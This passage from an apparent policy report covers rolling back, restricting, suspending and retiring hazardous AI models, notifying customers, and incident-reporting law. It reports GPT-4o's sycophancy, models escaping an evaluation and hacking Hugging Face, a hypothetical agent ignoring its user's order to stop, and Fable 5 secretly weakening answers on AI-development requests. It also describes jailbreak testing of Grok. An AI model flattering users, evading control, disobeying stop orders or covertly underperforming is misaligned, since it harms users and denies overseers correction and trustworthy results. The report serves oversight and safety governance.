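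The rollback caused little disruption. Users lost whatever else the update had improved, but hardly anyone could have built a product around a three-day-old version. O'Brien and colleagues make a similar point about two earlier chatbots, Microsoft's Tay and Meta's Galactica, which their owners withdrew after 16 hours and three days, respectively. O'Brien and colleagues worry that companies will be less willing to withdraw a model once many products rely on it.

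A rollback removes only the faults that came with the update. If a jailbreak also works on the previous version, rolling back won't stop it, and the older version may have weaker safeguards. OpenAI's rollback of GPT-4o only returned flattery to the level the company had previously accepted, and The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) still describes the model as known for a people-pleasing style. OpenAI promised to treat such behaviour as a reason to block future launches.

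### Restricting Grok's image editing

xAI, the developer of Grok, had a harder problem because the hazard came from a feature it had chosen to offer. In late 2025 and early 2026, people on the social network X asked Grok to undress women and children in photographs, and it posted the results publicly. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, puts the number of images of child sexual abuse at 23,000 or more.

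The company first restricted users, limiting image generation to paying subscribers on 9 January after researchers found Grok producing thousands of non-consensual sexualised images an hour (Nolan, 2026). Paying users are easier to identify, but they can still make the images. Bloomberg's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026) also reported that the separate Grok app continued to let people generate images without subscribing.

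On 14 January X restricted the feature itself. *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok* (Kapoor, 2026) quotes the company as saying it had stopped the Grok account from editing images of real people to show them in revealing clothing, even for paying subscribers. It also blocked users from generating such images in places where they are illegal. By then Indonesia and Malaysia had blocked Grok altogether, and regulators in Britain and California had opened investigations.

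Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk's Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026) describes how nine reporters soon tested the new limits by uploading photographs of themselves to the Grok chatbot and asking for sexualised versions, often adding that the person pictured had not consented. Between 14 and 16 January, Grok complied with 45 of 55 requests (82%), according to a summary by dev.ua. According to Particle.news' *New Tests Find Musk's Grok Still Generates Non‑Consensual Sexualized Images*, it complied with 29 of 43 (67%) in a later round, while OpenAI's, Google's and Meta's systems refused comparable requests. The samples are too small to show whether Grok had improved between the rounds.

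These tests used the private chatbot, whereas X had mainly restricted Grok's public account, so people could still get such images from the chatbot and post them. A feature restriction therefore has to cover every product that gives access to the model, and the developer should test each one before announcing a fix. In June, International Business Times UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that explicit material was still on the platform. Ofcom, the British regulator, had called the January measures "a welcome development", but its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) was still open in October.

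xAI could have switched off all editing of photographs of people until its safeguards worked. That would have annoyed many legitimate users for some days or weeks. But the company's narrower steps didn't protect the people in the photographs, and they didn't prevent two countries from blocking the whole service.

### Access by verified identity

A developer can also limit who may use a dangerous ability before anyone misuses it. Anthropic limited Mythos 5 to its Glasswing partners, and OpenAI has a similar scheme called Daybreak. According to its *Changelog*, OpenAI introduced two levels of access in August 2026 for approved defenders, who may use the models only for security work that the system's owner has explicitly authorised. In November, OpenAI added a specialised model, GPT-6 Cyber.

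Such a list is also useful in an emergency, because the developer could cut off the public, including an unknown attacker, while approved users such as hospitals or power companies kept access. In June Anthropic used Mythos 5's list only during the recovery, when some US organisations got the model back five days before the public got Fable 5.

However, approved accounts are worth stealing. According to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026), outsiders had already reached the restricted Mythos model in April using information from a data breach. O'Brien and colleagues foresaw this problem in another of their scenarios, in which a company decides against keeping approved customers connected during a shutdown because attackers could break into those customers' accounts and continue from there.

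Verification also has to establish whichever fact the restriction depends on. Anthropic knew which organisations were using Mythos 5, but the government's order on 12 June was based on each person's nationality.

### The suspension of Fable 5

The government and Anthropic still disagree about what happened before that order. David Sacks, the White House adviser, wrote that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the bypass or withdraw the model, and that Amodei declined. Sacks said the government then acted "reluctantly" and wanted to lift the restriction once Anthropic had patched the flaw. He presented this as what he believed after talking to people inside and outside government, so his account is at least partly second-hand.

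Officials made similar complaints in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. One source said the company brushed off the government's initial concerns. An official said Anthropic had claimed Amodei was at a wellness retreat and could not be reached. Several sources said the government had told Anthropic beforehand that this release would be the first test of a new executive order on AI, which may explain why officials expected a quick response.

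A source close to Anthropic told Fox Business that there was no retreat and that executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes. The source also said the company never refused to fix anything and was told only of the 90-minute deadline in the first call.

The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. Sacks accused Anthropic of refusing both to fix the model and to withdraw it, and the company's defenders deny only that it refused a fix. In its statement that evening, Anthropic argued that a narrow potential jailbreak shouldn't cause the recall of a model used by hundreds of millions of people, so it probably resisted withdrawing Fable 5 voluntarily. A lasting fix within 90 minutes was impossible, since the new classifier took up to 18 days. Officials may have taken a request for more evidence as a refusal to act. It is unclear from the public record whether anyone discussed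 a temporary measure, such as blocking all security questions for a weekend.

### Why an order about foreigners cut off everyone

The directive did not require a general shutdown, as CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out. But it applied immediately to foreign nationals everywhere, and Anthropic couldn't identify them among its users.

Online services can usually estimate where a user is, but the order applied by nationality. It covered a French engineer in Boston but not an American in Paris. Many people also use Fable 5 through another company's product, and Anthropic may know only that company. Anthropic would have had to check the nationality of both its direct customers and those companies' users. Leaving the model on for anyone it couldn't check would have risked breaking the order.

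The law firm Greenberg Traurig says in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* that developers and their customers should consider whether they need internal controls to establish users' nationality. Such controls would make a future restriction more precise. But collecting identity documents from hundreds of millions of people is a large intrusion, and the stored documents would attract thieves. It seems more sensible to verify a limited number of important customers in advance, so that at least they can stay connected under such an order.

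The shutdown lasted until 1 July. The British member of parliament Tom Tugendhat complained that dozens of British hospitals and companies had lost access overnight, according to SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026). Anthropic lost revenue, and many of its employees could no longer use a model they had helped to build. In France, the politicians Jordan Bardella and Bruno Retailleau urged Europeans to back domestic suppliers such as Mistral. The suspension prevented attackers from using the reported technique on Fable 5 while engineers blocked it, but the benefit was probably small because, on Anthropic's evidence, attackers could have got the same results elsewhere.

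### What makes withdrawal costly, and how to lower the cost

The most direct drawback of removing a model is that requests to it fail, and software that has no alternative stops working. O'Brien and colleagues warn that in some industries this could cause large economic losses or even deaths. Fable 5 had been on the market for only three days, and it would have been harder to remove after a year.

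Users may also move to a model with weaker safeguards, because they still need one for their work. If enough people switch, withdrawing a model can make the market as a whole less safe, and it rewards the less careful company. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that developers could share the losses through a mutual insurance pool, as shipowners do, so that a company that withdraws a dangerous model doesn't bear the whole cost. The pool would need rules to stop members from neglecting safety because they are insured.

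Some users become attached to a particular model and may experience its replacement as a loss, even if the new model does better on every test. This attachment mattered a great deal for GPT-4o.

A fallback model reduces all these problems if somebody has tested it. During the June shutdown Anthropic's other models stayed available, so a customer could move to Opus 4.8. But a product that has only run on one model may process another model's answers incorrectly, or send it more text than it can handle. The customer should run typical tasks on both models in advance and practise switching. The developer should check that the fallback doesn't share the flaw. In the scenario with the sleeping chief executive, the company refuses to switch to any earlier model until it has tested that model for the same behaviour.

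Staged limits also help, because the developer can start with the riskiest accounts or features and widen the restriction only if that fails. Access can be restored in stages too, as Anthropic did with its two models, so that if something had gone wrong early on, fewer people would have lost access again.

Agreeing in advance on the criteria for a model's return can also make withdrawing it less disruptive. Sacks's condition was that Anthropic patch the jailbreak, but it didn't specify how often the technique could still succeed or who would check. O'Brien and colleagues want extensive testing before a model returns, ideally with outside auditors, and an extremely high bar for any model that could cause a catastrophe. They cite the COVID-19 vaccine trials as a precedent. When a participant fell ill, either the company or an independent safety board could pause a trial. Restarting it took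 more people's agreement, because the board first investigated and recommended whether to resume, and regulators then reviewed its advice.

For a jailbreak, the criteria might include:

- a maximum success rate for the technique, measured on variants that the developer didn't use in training;
- confirmation by an outside tester with access to the same evidence;
- a search of stored traffic for earlier use of the technique;
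- a named person or body that decides, and a date by which it must do so.

The date protects the developer from a suspension that nobody gets round to lifting. But many customer contracts guarantee that a model will be available for a minimum share of the time, and the threat of penalties can push a company to restore a dangerous model too early. O'Brien and colleagues recommend adding exceptions for emergencies to these contracts.

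### Retiring an old model

Deprecation is slower. The developer announces a retirement date and gives customers time to switch to another model. Companies mostly do it to free computing capacity for newer models, not because the old ones are dangerous. It can take a long time for a popular model, as it did for GPT-4o.

- **August 2025.** OpenAI removes GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launches GPT-5. Paying customers object, and it reverses the decision within 24 hours, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*.
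- **29 January 2026.** OpenAI (2026) gives users about two weeks' notice and says that only 0.1% still choose GPT-4o each day.
- **13 February.** GPT-4o leaves ChatGPT. Business and education customers keep it inside their custom assistants until 3 April, as OpenAI explains on its help pages.
- **31 March and 1 October.** Microsoft retires two dated versions of the model on its own cloud, with the date depending on the type of contract.
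- **14 October.** OpenAI tells developers that the remaining versions will leave its programming interface (API) on 14 January 2027.

On a service with hundreds of millions of users, a share of 0.1% can mean hundreds of thousands of people. Some valued the model's warmth. OpenAI said it had used the time since August to make its newer models friendlier and more adjustable, which probably made the final removal easier. VentureBeat relays a harsher opinion, that the campaign to keep GPT-4o was itself evidence of a problem, because the model had become so good at catering to people's preferences. If so, users' attachment is a poor reason to keep a sycophantic model, though the company should still withdraw it gently because of that attachment.

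The API version of GPT-4o will have outlasted the ChatGPT version by 11 months. If someone had found a serious flaw in the model in February, it would have disappeared from ChatGPT while thousands of other products could still use it. The usual notice periods make such gaps normal.

| Company and type of model | Minimum notice |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, generally available | 6 months |
| OpenAI, specialised versions and image models | 3 months |
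| OpenAI, previews | Can be as short as 2 weeks |
| Anthropic, publicly released | 60 days |

OpenAI may give less than its usual minimum of six months' notice when safety or compliance requires it. It gave only three months for the last versions of GPT-4o, without stating a reason in its schedule. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* promises 60 days' notice and states no exception for safety. A clear exception would help customers plan. Neither company's shutdown dates apply to every customer. Amazon Bedrock and the version of Claude that Google manages follow their own schedules, and OpenAI sometimes sells dedicated capacity to customers who want to keep a model after its shutdown date.

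Long notice periods leave many old models in service. In early December 2026 Anthropic listed 16 active models and two deprecated ones that still worked. Fable 5 remained active, with retirement no earlier than June 2027, even though the company had already released Fable 5.1 and 5.2. Mythos Preview, which found the attack on HAWK, had been deprecated since June but had no retirement date. If a new jailbreak works on the whole family, Anthropic may have to repair or restrict up to 18 models, and the oldest may be the least suited to newer safeguards. A developer that can't protect an old model properly has good reason to retire it earlier than planned.

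One advantage of hosted models is that when OpenAI shuts one down, customers' fine-tuned versions of it shut down too.

A retired model usually still exists. Anthropic has committed to preserving its models' weights for the long term and hopes to make past models public again one day. It retired Claude Opus 3 in January 2026 but still offers it to paying users, and to developers on request. *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* explains that Anthropic can't yet promise continued access to every model because the cost of serving old models grows roughly in proportion to their number. It also cites the models' possible welfare as a reason for keeping them.

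Stored weights let researchers check whether an old model had a newly discovered flaw, and they can serve as an emergency fallback. But a thief could steal them. Destroying the weights, the most drastic tool in O'Brien and colleagues' list, would make sense only for a model so dangerous that the risk of theft outweighs everything researchers could learn from it.

### Choosing the mildest sufficient step

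The right step depends on how severe the hazard is and how long the patch will take. Patch time matters because a sudden shutdown does much of its damage at the start, when products break. Let *F* be this one-off damage, *c* the cost of each day offline, *h* the harm that a suspension prevents each day, and *T* the number of days until the patch. Suspending the model is worthwhile when:

h × T > F + c × T

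If *h* is greater than *c*, suspension is worthwhile only when *T* exceeds F ÷ (h − c). Suppose *F* is 6, *c* is 1 and *h* is 3, all in the same units. The patch must then take more than three days for suspension to be worthwhile. If *h* is 61, the threshold falls to about two and a half hours. If *h* is below *c*, suspension is never worthwhile.

Nobody can measure these quantities precisely, but the formula shows which questions to debate. Only harm that attackers couldn't do with other tools belongs in *h*, so a jailbreak that adds nothing to what rival models offer gives almost no reason to suspend the model. A good fallback reduces both *F* and *c*, making a cautious decision easier to justify.

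The table turns this into a rough guide, using the levels of the draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale. Hazards outside cybersecurity need their own ratings. If an update caused the problem and the previous version doesn't have it, a rollback is usually the mildest step that works, whichever row of the table applies.

| Severity | Patch within a day | Patch within weeks | No patch in sight |
|---|---|---|---|
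| None or low (CJS-0 or 1) | Patch as usual | Keep the model on and watch for the technique | Keep it on and fix the flaw in the next model |
| Medium (CJS-2) | Keep it on while patching | Limit retries and tighten safeguards for risky accounts | Send the affected kinds of request to a tested fallback |
| High (CJS-3) | Switch off the affected feature until the patch works | Limit the feature to verified users | Limit the whole model to verified users |
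| Critical (CJS-4) | Suspend public access until the patch works | Suspend public access; keep only essential verified users with secure accounts | Suspend it for everyone and retire it without the usual notice |

By Anthropic's rating, Fable 5 belonged in the top row in June and could have stayed available while engineers trained the classifier. Officials who believed the bypass gave users access to a cyberweapon would have put it in one of the bottom two rows. When the parties disagree this much and the tests aren't finished, the developer could act on the more severe rating for a fixed period, perhaps 72 hours, then restore access unless someone produces evidence for continuing the restriction.

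## Notifying customers, users and regulators

A developer can patch or suspend a hosted model without its customers' help, but it usually can't see what they have connected the model to. The developer therefore needs to tell them about the hazard, often before the patch is ready.

### Who needs to know

| Audience | What they can do with the news | What they need most |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud resellers | Deploy the fix, add filters, warn their own customers | Early private notice, with enough detail to test the fix |
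| Downstream deployers | Reduce an agent's permissions, switch to a fallback, search their own logs | The conditions that make the hazard matter, and the date the model's behaviour will change |
| Makers of derivatives | Rebuild on repaired weights, retest, warn their users | The exact files affected |
| End users | Recheck earlier answers, stop risky uses, report odd behaviour | A short account in plain language |
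| Regulators | Warn other developers and critical services, look for patterns | The evidence, and what the developer has done so far |

Resellers need to be notified first because many customers deal only with them. Before Fable 5 returned, Anthropic gave users of its own services a date but told cloud customers only that access would be restored as quickly as possible. Those customers had to wait for their cloud provider to tell them more.

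Deployers may also hold evidence that the developer lacks, especially if they are exempt from the developer's data retention. To find it, they need to know what to search for, but describing the suspicious prompts precisely would come close to publishing the technique. The developer could instead give them a detection tool to run on their own records.

Developers can easily forget to notify end users once they have fixed the model. OpenAI's rollback of GPT-4o in April 2025 stopped the model's flattery, but it did not help anyone who had already quit a job or stopped taking medicine with the model's encouragement. A useful notice for this kind of hazard gives the dates of the fault and suggests that users reconsider any serious advice they received during that period.

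Makers of derivative models have the most work to do. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that a host can roll out a fix to everyone, while a fix to open weights works only if downstream developers choose to adopt it. They also warn that a few base models underlie a large share of applications, so one unresolved flaw can cause failures in many products at once. To adopt a fix, the maker of a derivative has to repeat the fine-tuning on the repaired weights and then test the result, because even fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's safeguards.

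### What a useful notice contains

Software companies have decades of practice in writing security advisories, and most of the items carry over to models with some changes.

| Item | Software advisory | Notice about a hosted model |
|---|---|---|
| What is affected | A range of version numbers | The dated model name, the period, and each route by which customers reach it |
| Conditions | Settings that expose the flaw | Tools, permissions and kinds of task that make the hazard matter |
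| Severity | A CVSS score | A rating, its date, the models used for comparison, and any known misuse |
| Interim measures | Turn off a feature or block outside connections | Restrict tools, require human approval, or switch to a fallback |
| Fix | A version to install | The date the safeguards change on each route, and how often the technique still works |
| Deadline | When the customer should have installed the patch | When the developer will restrict or change the model |
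| Contact | Where to ask questions | The same, plus a way to report suspected misuse |

Notices about AI models differ from software notices most in the fix and the deadline. Customers of a hosted model have nothing to install, so the developer has to tell them when the model's behavior will change. Deployers who know the date can test their products in advance.

Below is a sample for an imaginary hosted model called Heron 3.

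> **Security notice H3-2027-04, first version, 1 March 2027, 17:00 UTC.** A user can get Heron 3 to attack computer networks when it runs as an agent with command-line access. We have not seen this in ordinary chat. The problem affects every version of Heron 3 since 12 January 2027, on our own service and on both cloud partners. The technique fails on Heron 3 Mini, and we are still testing Heron 2. We rated the severity high (CJS-3) today after comparing three other models. We have found no misuse so far and are still searching our logs. **We ask you to remove command-line access now from users you have not verified, or to have a person approve each command, and to keep all logs since 12 January.** A temporary filter is live on all routes, and a retrained classifier will follow by 22 March on our service and by 24 March on the clouds. Both will block some legitimate security work, and your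 software will receive a refusal marked "cyber". We will publish the technique's remaining success rate. **From 3 March, 17:00 UTC, only verified organisations can give Heron 3 command-line access,** so you will need to apply before then to avoid an interruption. We will post the next update by 2 March, 17:00 UTC, or sooner if we find misuse. Our security desk takes questions and reports of misuse at any hour.

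The notice contains no prompt and doesn't explain how the technique works. It does mention command-line access so that customers can tell which permission to remove, although this gives attackers a small hint.

If Heron 3 were an open-weight model, several lines would have to change. "Affected" would list the files with their cryptographic hashes, short codes calculated from a file's contents, so that people could check whether they have an affected file. The developer could not say that it had found no misuse, because it would have no logs to search. Under "Fix", the developer would name new weights to download and tell makers of derivatives to rebuild and retest. It could set a date for taking down the old files, but nobody could enforce a deadline on existing copies.

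The notice would also have to reach people the developer has never dealt with. The developer could post it on the model's page at each hosting platform and include it in the files that come with the new weights. Anyone who has made a derivative model would then have to pass it on. Finding these people is a separate problem.

### Vulnerability numbers and component inventories

In ordinary software, computers do much of this work. For example, the public record for the Log4Shell flaw, CVE-2021-44228, lists the affected versions of the logging tool Log4j. A company can keep a software bill of materials (SBOM), an inventory of the components in each of its products. If the inventory includes version 2.14.1 of Log4j, a scanner matches it to the record and alerts the company, even if nobody there has heard about the flaw.

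This matching depends on a version number that identifies the same code everywhere, and a hosted model often doesn't have one. Two customers may use nominally the same model on the same day with different safeguards.

Jailbreaks also fit poorly in a catalogue of flaws such as CVE, where a record normally describes one flaw in one product or shared piece of code. If a jailbreak works on eight companies' models, giving it eight CVE numbers would hide the common cause, while giving it one would create a record with no single owner and no single fix. A record also lists each version as affected or not, which doesn't suit a patch that only makes the jailbreak work less often. A new elicitation method can't be numbered because it isn't a flaw.

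Some flaws in AI products receive CVE numbers. In 2025 Microsoft assigned CVE-2025-32711 to a flaw in its Copilot assistant that could let a specially written email extract a company's private data. Microsoft repaired it on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. The CVE system fits this case well because data crossed a boundary that the product was supposed to enforce. It fits less well when a model explains something dangerous to a person who asked for it, because no such boundary is crossed.

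Software inventories handle AI models somewhat better. The two main formats for a software bill of materials (SBOM), SPDX and CycloneDX, both have fields for AI models and their training data. An inventory can identify an exact open-weight model by its file's hash, but even slight compression or fine-tuning changes the hash, so a scanner looking for the original will miss the derivative. Customers using a hosted model have no file to record.

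A deployer can still keep a useful list by hand. For each product, it could record the dated model name, whether access is direct or through a cloud provider, the tools the model can use, and the fallback model, which is easy to miss. A product built on Fable 5 also relies on an older model, such as Claude Opus 4.8, to answer blocked requests, so a deployer that has listed only Fable 5 might ignore a notice about the older model.

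Progress in 2026 has been mostly in reporting flaws and rating their severity. FLARE-AI helps people who find flaws send reports, but customers can't search it for flaws in the models they use. The draft CJS scale would give notices a common severity rating, though it doesn't identify the flaw. Until a shared catalogue of model flaws is widely used, developers could number their own notices and publish them in a machine-readable form, which would at least let customers' software check for new ones.

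### Silent changes to a live model

A developer can also fix a hosted model without telling anyone. According to the system card that Anthropic published with Fable 5 in June 2026, the model would identify requests about developing frontier language models and limit its effectiveness on them without notifying the user. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) describes a huge outcry. By 11 June, two days after the launch, Anthropic had apologised and promised to make the limits visible. Flagged requests would get the same fallback as those about cybersecurity and biology.

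Anthropic's explanation also applies to patches. A visible safeguard has to be robust because people can probe it, and making it robust takes time. An invisible one can target a narrower set of requests, which allowed the company to ship quickly with very few false positives. Anthropic concluded that this had been the wrong tradeoff. Willison welcomed the change but would prefer that Anthropic drop the restriction on AI development.

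An attacker who sees a refusal knows the attempt has failed and can reword the request and try again. A hidden limit removes that signal, but it works best against people who can't check the answers. Someone who asks for an exploit can test it or put the same request to another model, while a researcher who gets a subtly worse answer to an open question may never find out. A low false-positive rate also helps less when each false positive does more damage. After a visible refusal, the user can go elsewhere, but someone who receives a deliberately weakened answer may build on it for weeks.

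Hidden limits also make test results and other evidence about a model less reliable for everyone else. An outside tester might conclude that the model lacks an ability that a limit is suppressing, and a deployer might spend days looking for a fault in its own code. Once customers know about one hidden limit, they can reasonably suspect another whenever the model performs badly.

The law requires developers to give notice in only some cases. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) requires a developer to publish a report by the day it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of one. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the act in a database of AI laws, shows that each large developer must describe in its own safety framework how it decides when a modification is substantial. A developer that adds a classifier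 without changing the model itself might well not have to publish a new report.

A developer may have reason to stay silent briefly when a jailbreak is severe and the fix hasn't reached every server, since an announcement would direct attackers to the unpatched ones. A few hours or days should be enough. The developer could then publish the date of the change, the kinds of request it affects and its likely side effects, without disclosing the threshold or the training examples.

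### What a notice gives away

A developer could send the first notice only to resellers and important customers and ask them to keep it confidential. This makes sense for technical details that resellers need for testing. But a message to thousands of businesses will leak, and some of the recipients may be attackers, so it is safer to write any wide notice assuming attackers will read it.

How much a notice helps attackers depends on what it contains. Contact details and the date of the next update are useless to them. A list of affected versions is harmless if the fix is live everywhere, but it helps an attacker if one cloud provider is still running the old safeguards. The conditions that trigger the hazard are the hardest part to judge, because an attacker can exploit the same detail a customer needs to know which tool to disable. One approach is to leave out any sentence that wouldn't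 change what a customer does.

Keeping quiet about a fix offers limited protection, because anyone who regularly tests a hosted model can notice that it has started refusing something it used to do. Attackers have long compared software before and after a patch to find out what the vendor fixed. With open weights, they can keep both versions and do the same, so a quiet update would mostly prevent customers from learning about the hazard.

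For a minor jailbreak that the developer has already blocked, an entry in a public changelog is probably enough, because customers would learn to ignore frequent alerts about trivial findings. An immediate direct notice makes most sense if customers can reduce the danger themselves, if the fix will break their products, or if someone has already used the technique.

### Legal deadlines for telling regulators

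Three US states have passed laws requiring developers to report incidents involving frontier models, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Only California's is in force. The dates and deadlines below, which include those in the European rules and Anthropic's own promise, are current as of early December 2026.

| Rule | Status | Deadline | Does a jailbreak that harmed nobody trigger it? |
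|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | No |
| New York, RAISE Act | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | 72 hours from a determination or reasonable belief; 24 hours for the same imminent risks | No |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Most provisions take effect 1 January 2027 | 72 hours from reasonable belief; 24 hours for the same imminent risks | Probably not |
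| EU code of practice | Voluntary, but implements a binding duty | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm | No incident report, but perhaps an updated model report |
| Anthropic's promise to the US government | Voluntary, since June 2026 | "Quickly" | Yes, if it is "significant" |

California's deadlines apply to a "critical safety incident", which the act defines in four ways. The first is unauthorised access to, or modification or theft of, a model's weights that results in death or bodily injury. The second is loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury. The third is harm from a "catastrophic risk" that has come true. Roughly, this means a single incident in which a model materially contributes to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to over $1 billion in damage. The fourth, which requires no injury, is a model deceiving its developer to get round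 controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such deception, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

A jailbreak that has hurt nobody meets none of these definitions. The last one requires the model to deceive its developer, but in a jailbreak a user tricks the model. The 24-hour rule doesn't apply either, because it covers only critical safety incidents that also threaten lives. Amazon's report on Fable 5 would therefore not have triggered any reporting deadline under SB 53, even if Anthropic had rated the jailbreak critical.

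SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk can leave out even large harms, because it counts a cyberattack only if the model acts with no meaningful human oversight. A criminal who directs each step of a jailbroken model's attack might do over $1 billion in damage without creating a reportable incident. The act is stricter than the CJS scale about information available elsewhere. It excludes such information only if people can get it from a source other than a foundation model, so a developer can't claim the exclusion by showing that a competitor's model gives the same answer.

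New York State Senate's *Section 1420 Definitions* (2026) copies these definitions almost word for word. The main difference is the reporting deadline. New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026) gives the developer 72 hours from when it determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. Without the second condition, a company could delay the deadline by putting off its conclusion. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that the attorney general announced a dedicated enforcement unit on 17 November and that a new office in the financial regulator had opened registration for large developers.

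Illinois also set reporting deadlines of 72 hours and 24 hours, and developers there report to a state agency and the attorney general, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) says the legislature largely modelled the act on the other two, so a harmless jailbreak is unlikely to require a report in Illinois either.

New York considered an allowance for open-weight models under which a report about a model modified by an unaffiliated third party could describe the limits of the developer's knowledge. The allowance appears in the governor's signing memo, reproduced in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), but not in the RAISE Act's reporting section. A developer can presumably still describe those limits, since the form requires little more than the date, a short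 description and the reasons the incident qualifies.

### The European deadlines

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay. A code of practice sets specific deadlines. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the code as a voluntary tool for complying with the act. Developers may comply by other means, but the European Commission can enforce the underlying rules from 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

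The safety chapter of the code, reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, sets the time for a first report by the type of harm:

- **Two days** for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure.
- **Five days** for a serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model's weights.
- **Ten days** for a death.
- **Fifteen days** for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights obligations.

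The reporting period starts when the developer learns that its model was involved, and the developer must report even if it only has a reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm. The first report covers the dates, the harm, the chain of events, the model, the evidence of its involvement, the response so far and any recommendation for the authorities. The developer then sends an update at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report analyzing the causes within 60 days of resolving it.

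A jailbreak that has caused no harm doesn't require any of this, but another part of the code may require the developer to update the report it gave the EU's AI Office before releasing the model. That report explains why the model's risks are acceptable, and the developer has to update it if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined the explanation. The code's examples include near misses, in which a serious incident could have happened but didn't, and developments suggesting that the original assessment was materially inaccurate. A universal jailbreak of a dangerous model would probably require an update, while a trick that unlocks routine debugging would not.

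This is the only one of the public rules that clearly covers a serious hazard before anyone gets hurt, but it is slow. The developer has a "reasonable" time to complete the update and must give the AI Office access to it within five business days of approving it. If the office accepts that the developer is acting in good faith, the developer can send an interim report and take up to 15 business days to provide the full one.

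Anthropic's promise to tell US officials about significant jailbreaks could work faster. It also covers patterns of misuse, and the company said it would share its threat intelligence reports before publishing them. But it set no deadline and didn't define "significant".

### Should harmless incidents count?

The harm threshold was first tested in practice in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI's models escaped an evaluation and hacked the hosting platform Hugging Face. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that SB 53 did not cover the incident and that Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the act, called this a mistake. OpenAI had opposed SB 53 but asked California to strengthen it after the hack, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026).

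Researchers disagree about what counts as an AI incident. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) notes that no consensus definition had emerged by July 2025. Its own working definition includes near misses, in keeping with safety science. Near misses reveal the same weaknesses as disasters and are much more common. If regulators hear only about incidents with deaths or billion-dollar losses, they will have very few cases to learn from, and will learn of each one only after the harm has occurred.

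A small state office could not read a report on every minor variant of a jailbreak, and a duty to report everything might also discourage developers from looking for jailbreaks. A reasonable compromise would be to require a report once a developer has reproduced a jailbreak and rated it high or critical, or has found someone using it for a serious attack. An outside body would have to audit the ratings, because this rule would give developers one more reason to keep them low.

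Fear of punishment may discourage reporting too. The European Commission has said that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, from act legal, compares this with the rules for data breaches, where a report doesn't automatically lead to sanctions, but says it is not yet clear whether the principle will hold in practice.

### One incident against every clock

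Suppose Heron 3's developer is subject to all three state laws, has signed the EU code and has made the same promise to the US government as Anthropic has. The table follows the jailbreak described in the sample notice, counting each day as 24 hours.

| Hour | Date and time (UTC) | Event | Effect on the deadlines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Mon 1 March, 09:00 | A researcher reports the jailbreak | None |
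| 6 | Mon 1 March, 15:00 | Engineers reproduce it and rate it high | Promised notice to US officials; EU model report may need an update |
| 8 | Mon 1 March, 17:00 | Customers receive the notice | None |
| 30 | Tue 2 March, 15:00 | Logs show that a user's agent broke into a hospital group in New York and Belgium and encrypted its records, which the group can restore from backups | EU five-day clock starts |
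| 52 | Wed 3 March, 13:00 | The developer learns that the attack delayed treatment and a patient died, that the agent had ignored its user's order to stop, and that its malware is still spreading to other hospitals | All the state clocks start |
| 76 | Thu 4 March, 13:00 | | 24-hour disclosure due under all three state laws |
| 124 | Sat 6 March, 13:00 | | New York and Illinois reports due |
| 150 | Sun 7 March, 15:00 | | First EU report due |
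| 412 | Thu 18 March, 13:00 | | California report due |

For the first 30 hours, no law sets a deadline for an incident report, although the developer already knows about a serious jailbreak. The break-in at hour 30 triggers the EU's reporting deadline but probably not any state's, because apparently nobody was injured and the losses are far below $1 billion. If the hospitals had permanently lost their systems, the first EU report would have been due at hour 78.

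At hour 52 the incident becomes a loss of control that has caused a death. If the agent had obeyed its user throughout instead of ignoring an order, the developer could argue that nobody had lost control of it, and the death might not be reportable in California or New York. A regulator might answer that a jailbroken model is already outside its developer's control. Neither state's act defines "loss of control". This argument doesn't arise under the EU code, where the only test is whether the model's involvement led to the death. The developer would have ten days to report the death, but could include it in the five-day report.

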